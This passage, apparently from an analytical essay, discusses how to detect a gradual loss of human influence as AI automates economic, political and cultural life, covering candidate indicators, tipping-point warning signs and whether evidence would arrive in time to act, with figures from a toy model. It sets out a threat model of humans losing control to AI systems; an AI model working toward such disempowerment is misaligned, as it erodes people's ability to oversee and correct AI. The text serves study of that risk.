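All of these indicators are economic, so a filter that used only them could refine the estimate of the direct push in one domain while providing almost no information about the couplings. For politics, researchers have yearly democracy scores like the one Ross used for oil states. These mostly record institutions and rights, which could stay intact even if officials stopped depending on citizens. Sahoo's proposed indicator, how often officials challenge an AI system's recommendations, is more relevant, and ministries could start logging it now. For culture, AI companies could repeat the analysis of AI conversations in *Who's in Charge?* every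 year to build a series.

Starting to collect data early matters more than choosing the perfect measure, because a series that begins after a shock can't show what the shock changed. All the waiting times given above also run from the first measurement.

### Warning signs near a threshold

Ecologists and climate scientists look for signs that a system is approaching a tipping point without first estimating its parameters. Near the tipping point, a system recovers more slowly from small shocks, so its fluctuations grow larger and last longer. In the bent version of the three-domain model, a small extra loss takes about 7 years to halve when AI exerts no direct push, and about 18 years when the push is 0.005. Just below the critical push of about 0.006, recovery almost stops.

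Nobody can time an 18-year recovery in much less than 18 years, so the usual shortcut is to measure the correlation between each year's reading and the previous one. In the linear model, this correlation is 0.94 at a g of 0.2 and 0.99 at 0.45. With 50 yearly readings, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.05, as large as the difference between those two values. Errors in the readings also lower the measured correlation, which makes recovery look faster, and the danger smaller, than it is.

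False alarms are just as likely. A decade with a pandemic and a financial crisis would produce larger fluctuations even if every coupling stayed the same, and a change in survey wording might too. The signals also fail if pressure on the system grows quickly, because the system can cross the threshold before its slower recovery becomes visible. They are most useful for systems that produce thousands of readings while conditions change slowly, whereas human influence provides fewer readings and its conditions change faster.

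### Would the evidence come in time?

Whether the evidence arrives in time to act depends on the shape of the coupling and the speed of automation. In the linear model with a g of 0.55, people have lost 11% of their influence by the time the evidence reaches two standard errors. Total loss is still about 90 years away at that point, so even waiting 35 years would leave time to act.

Delay is more dangerous in the bent model. If the push jumps to 0.02 a year, society passes the threshold, a loss of about 19%, after 12.5 years. Bringing the push back to 0.005 after that is too late. If yearly readings err by 2 points, researchers who know the push and the restoring rate need ten years to tell this society from one with no feedback, whose losses would level off at 20%. That leaves two and a half years to persuade a government and carry out a response. If the researchers have to estimate the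 push as well, the evidence will probably arrive too late.

If a government waits for statistical proof that one kind of influence affects another, instead of acting on earlier signs such as the share of its revenue that comes from taxing wages, it is relying on automation being slow.
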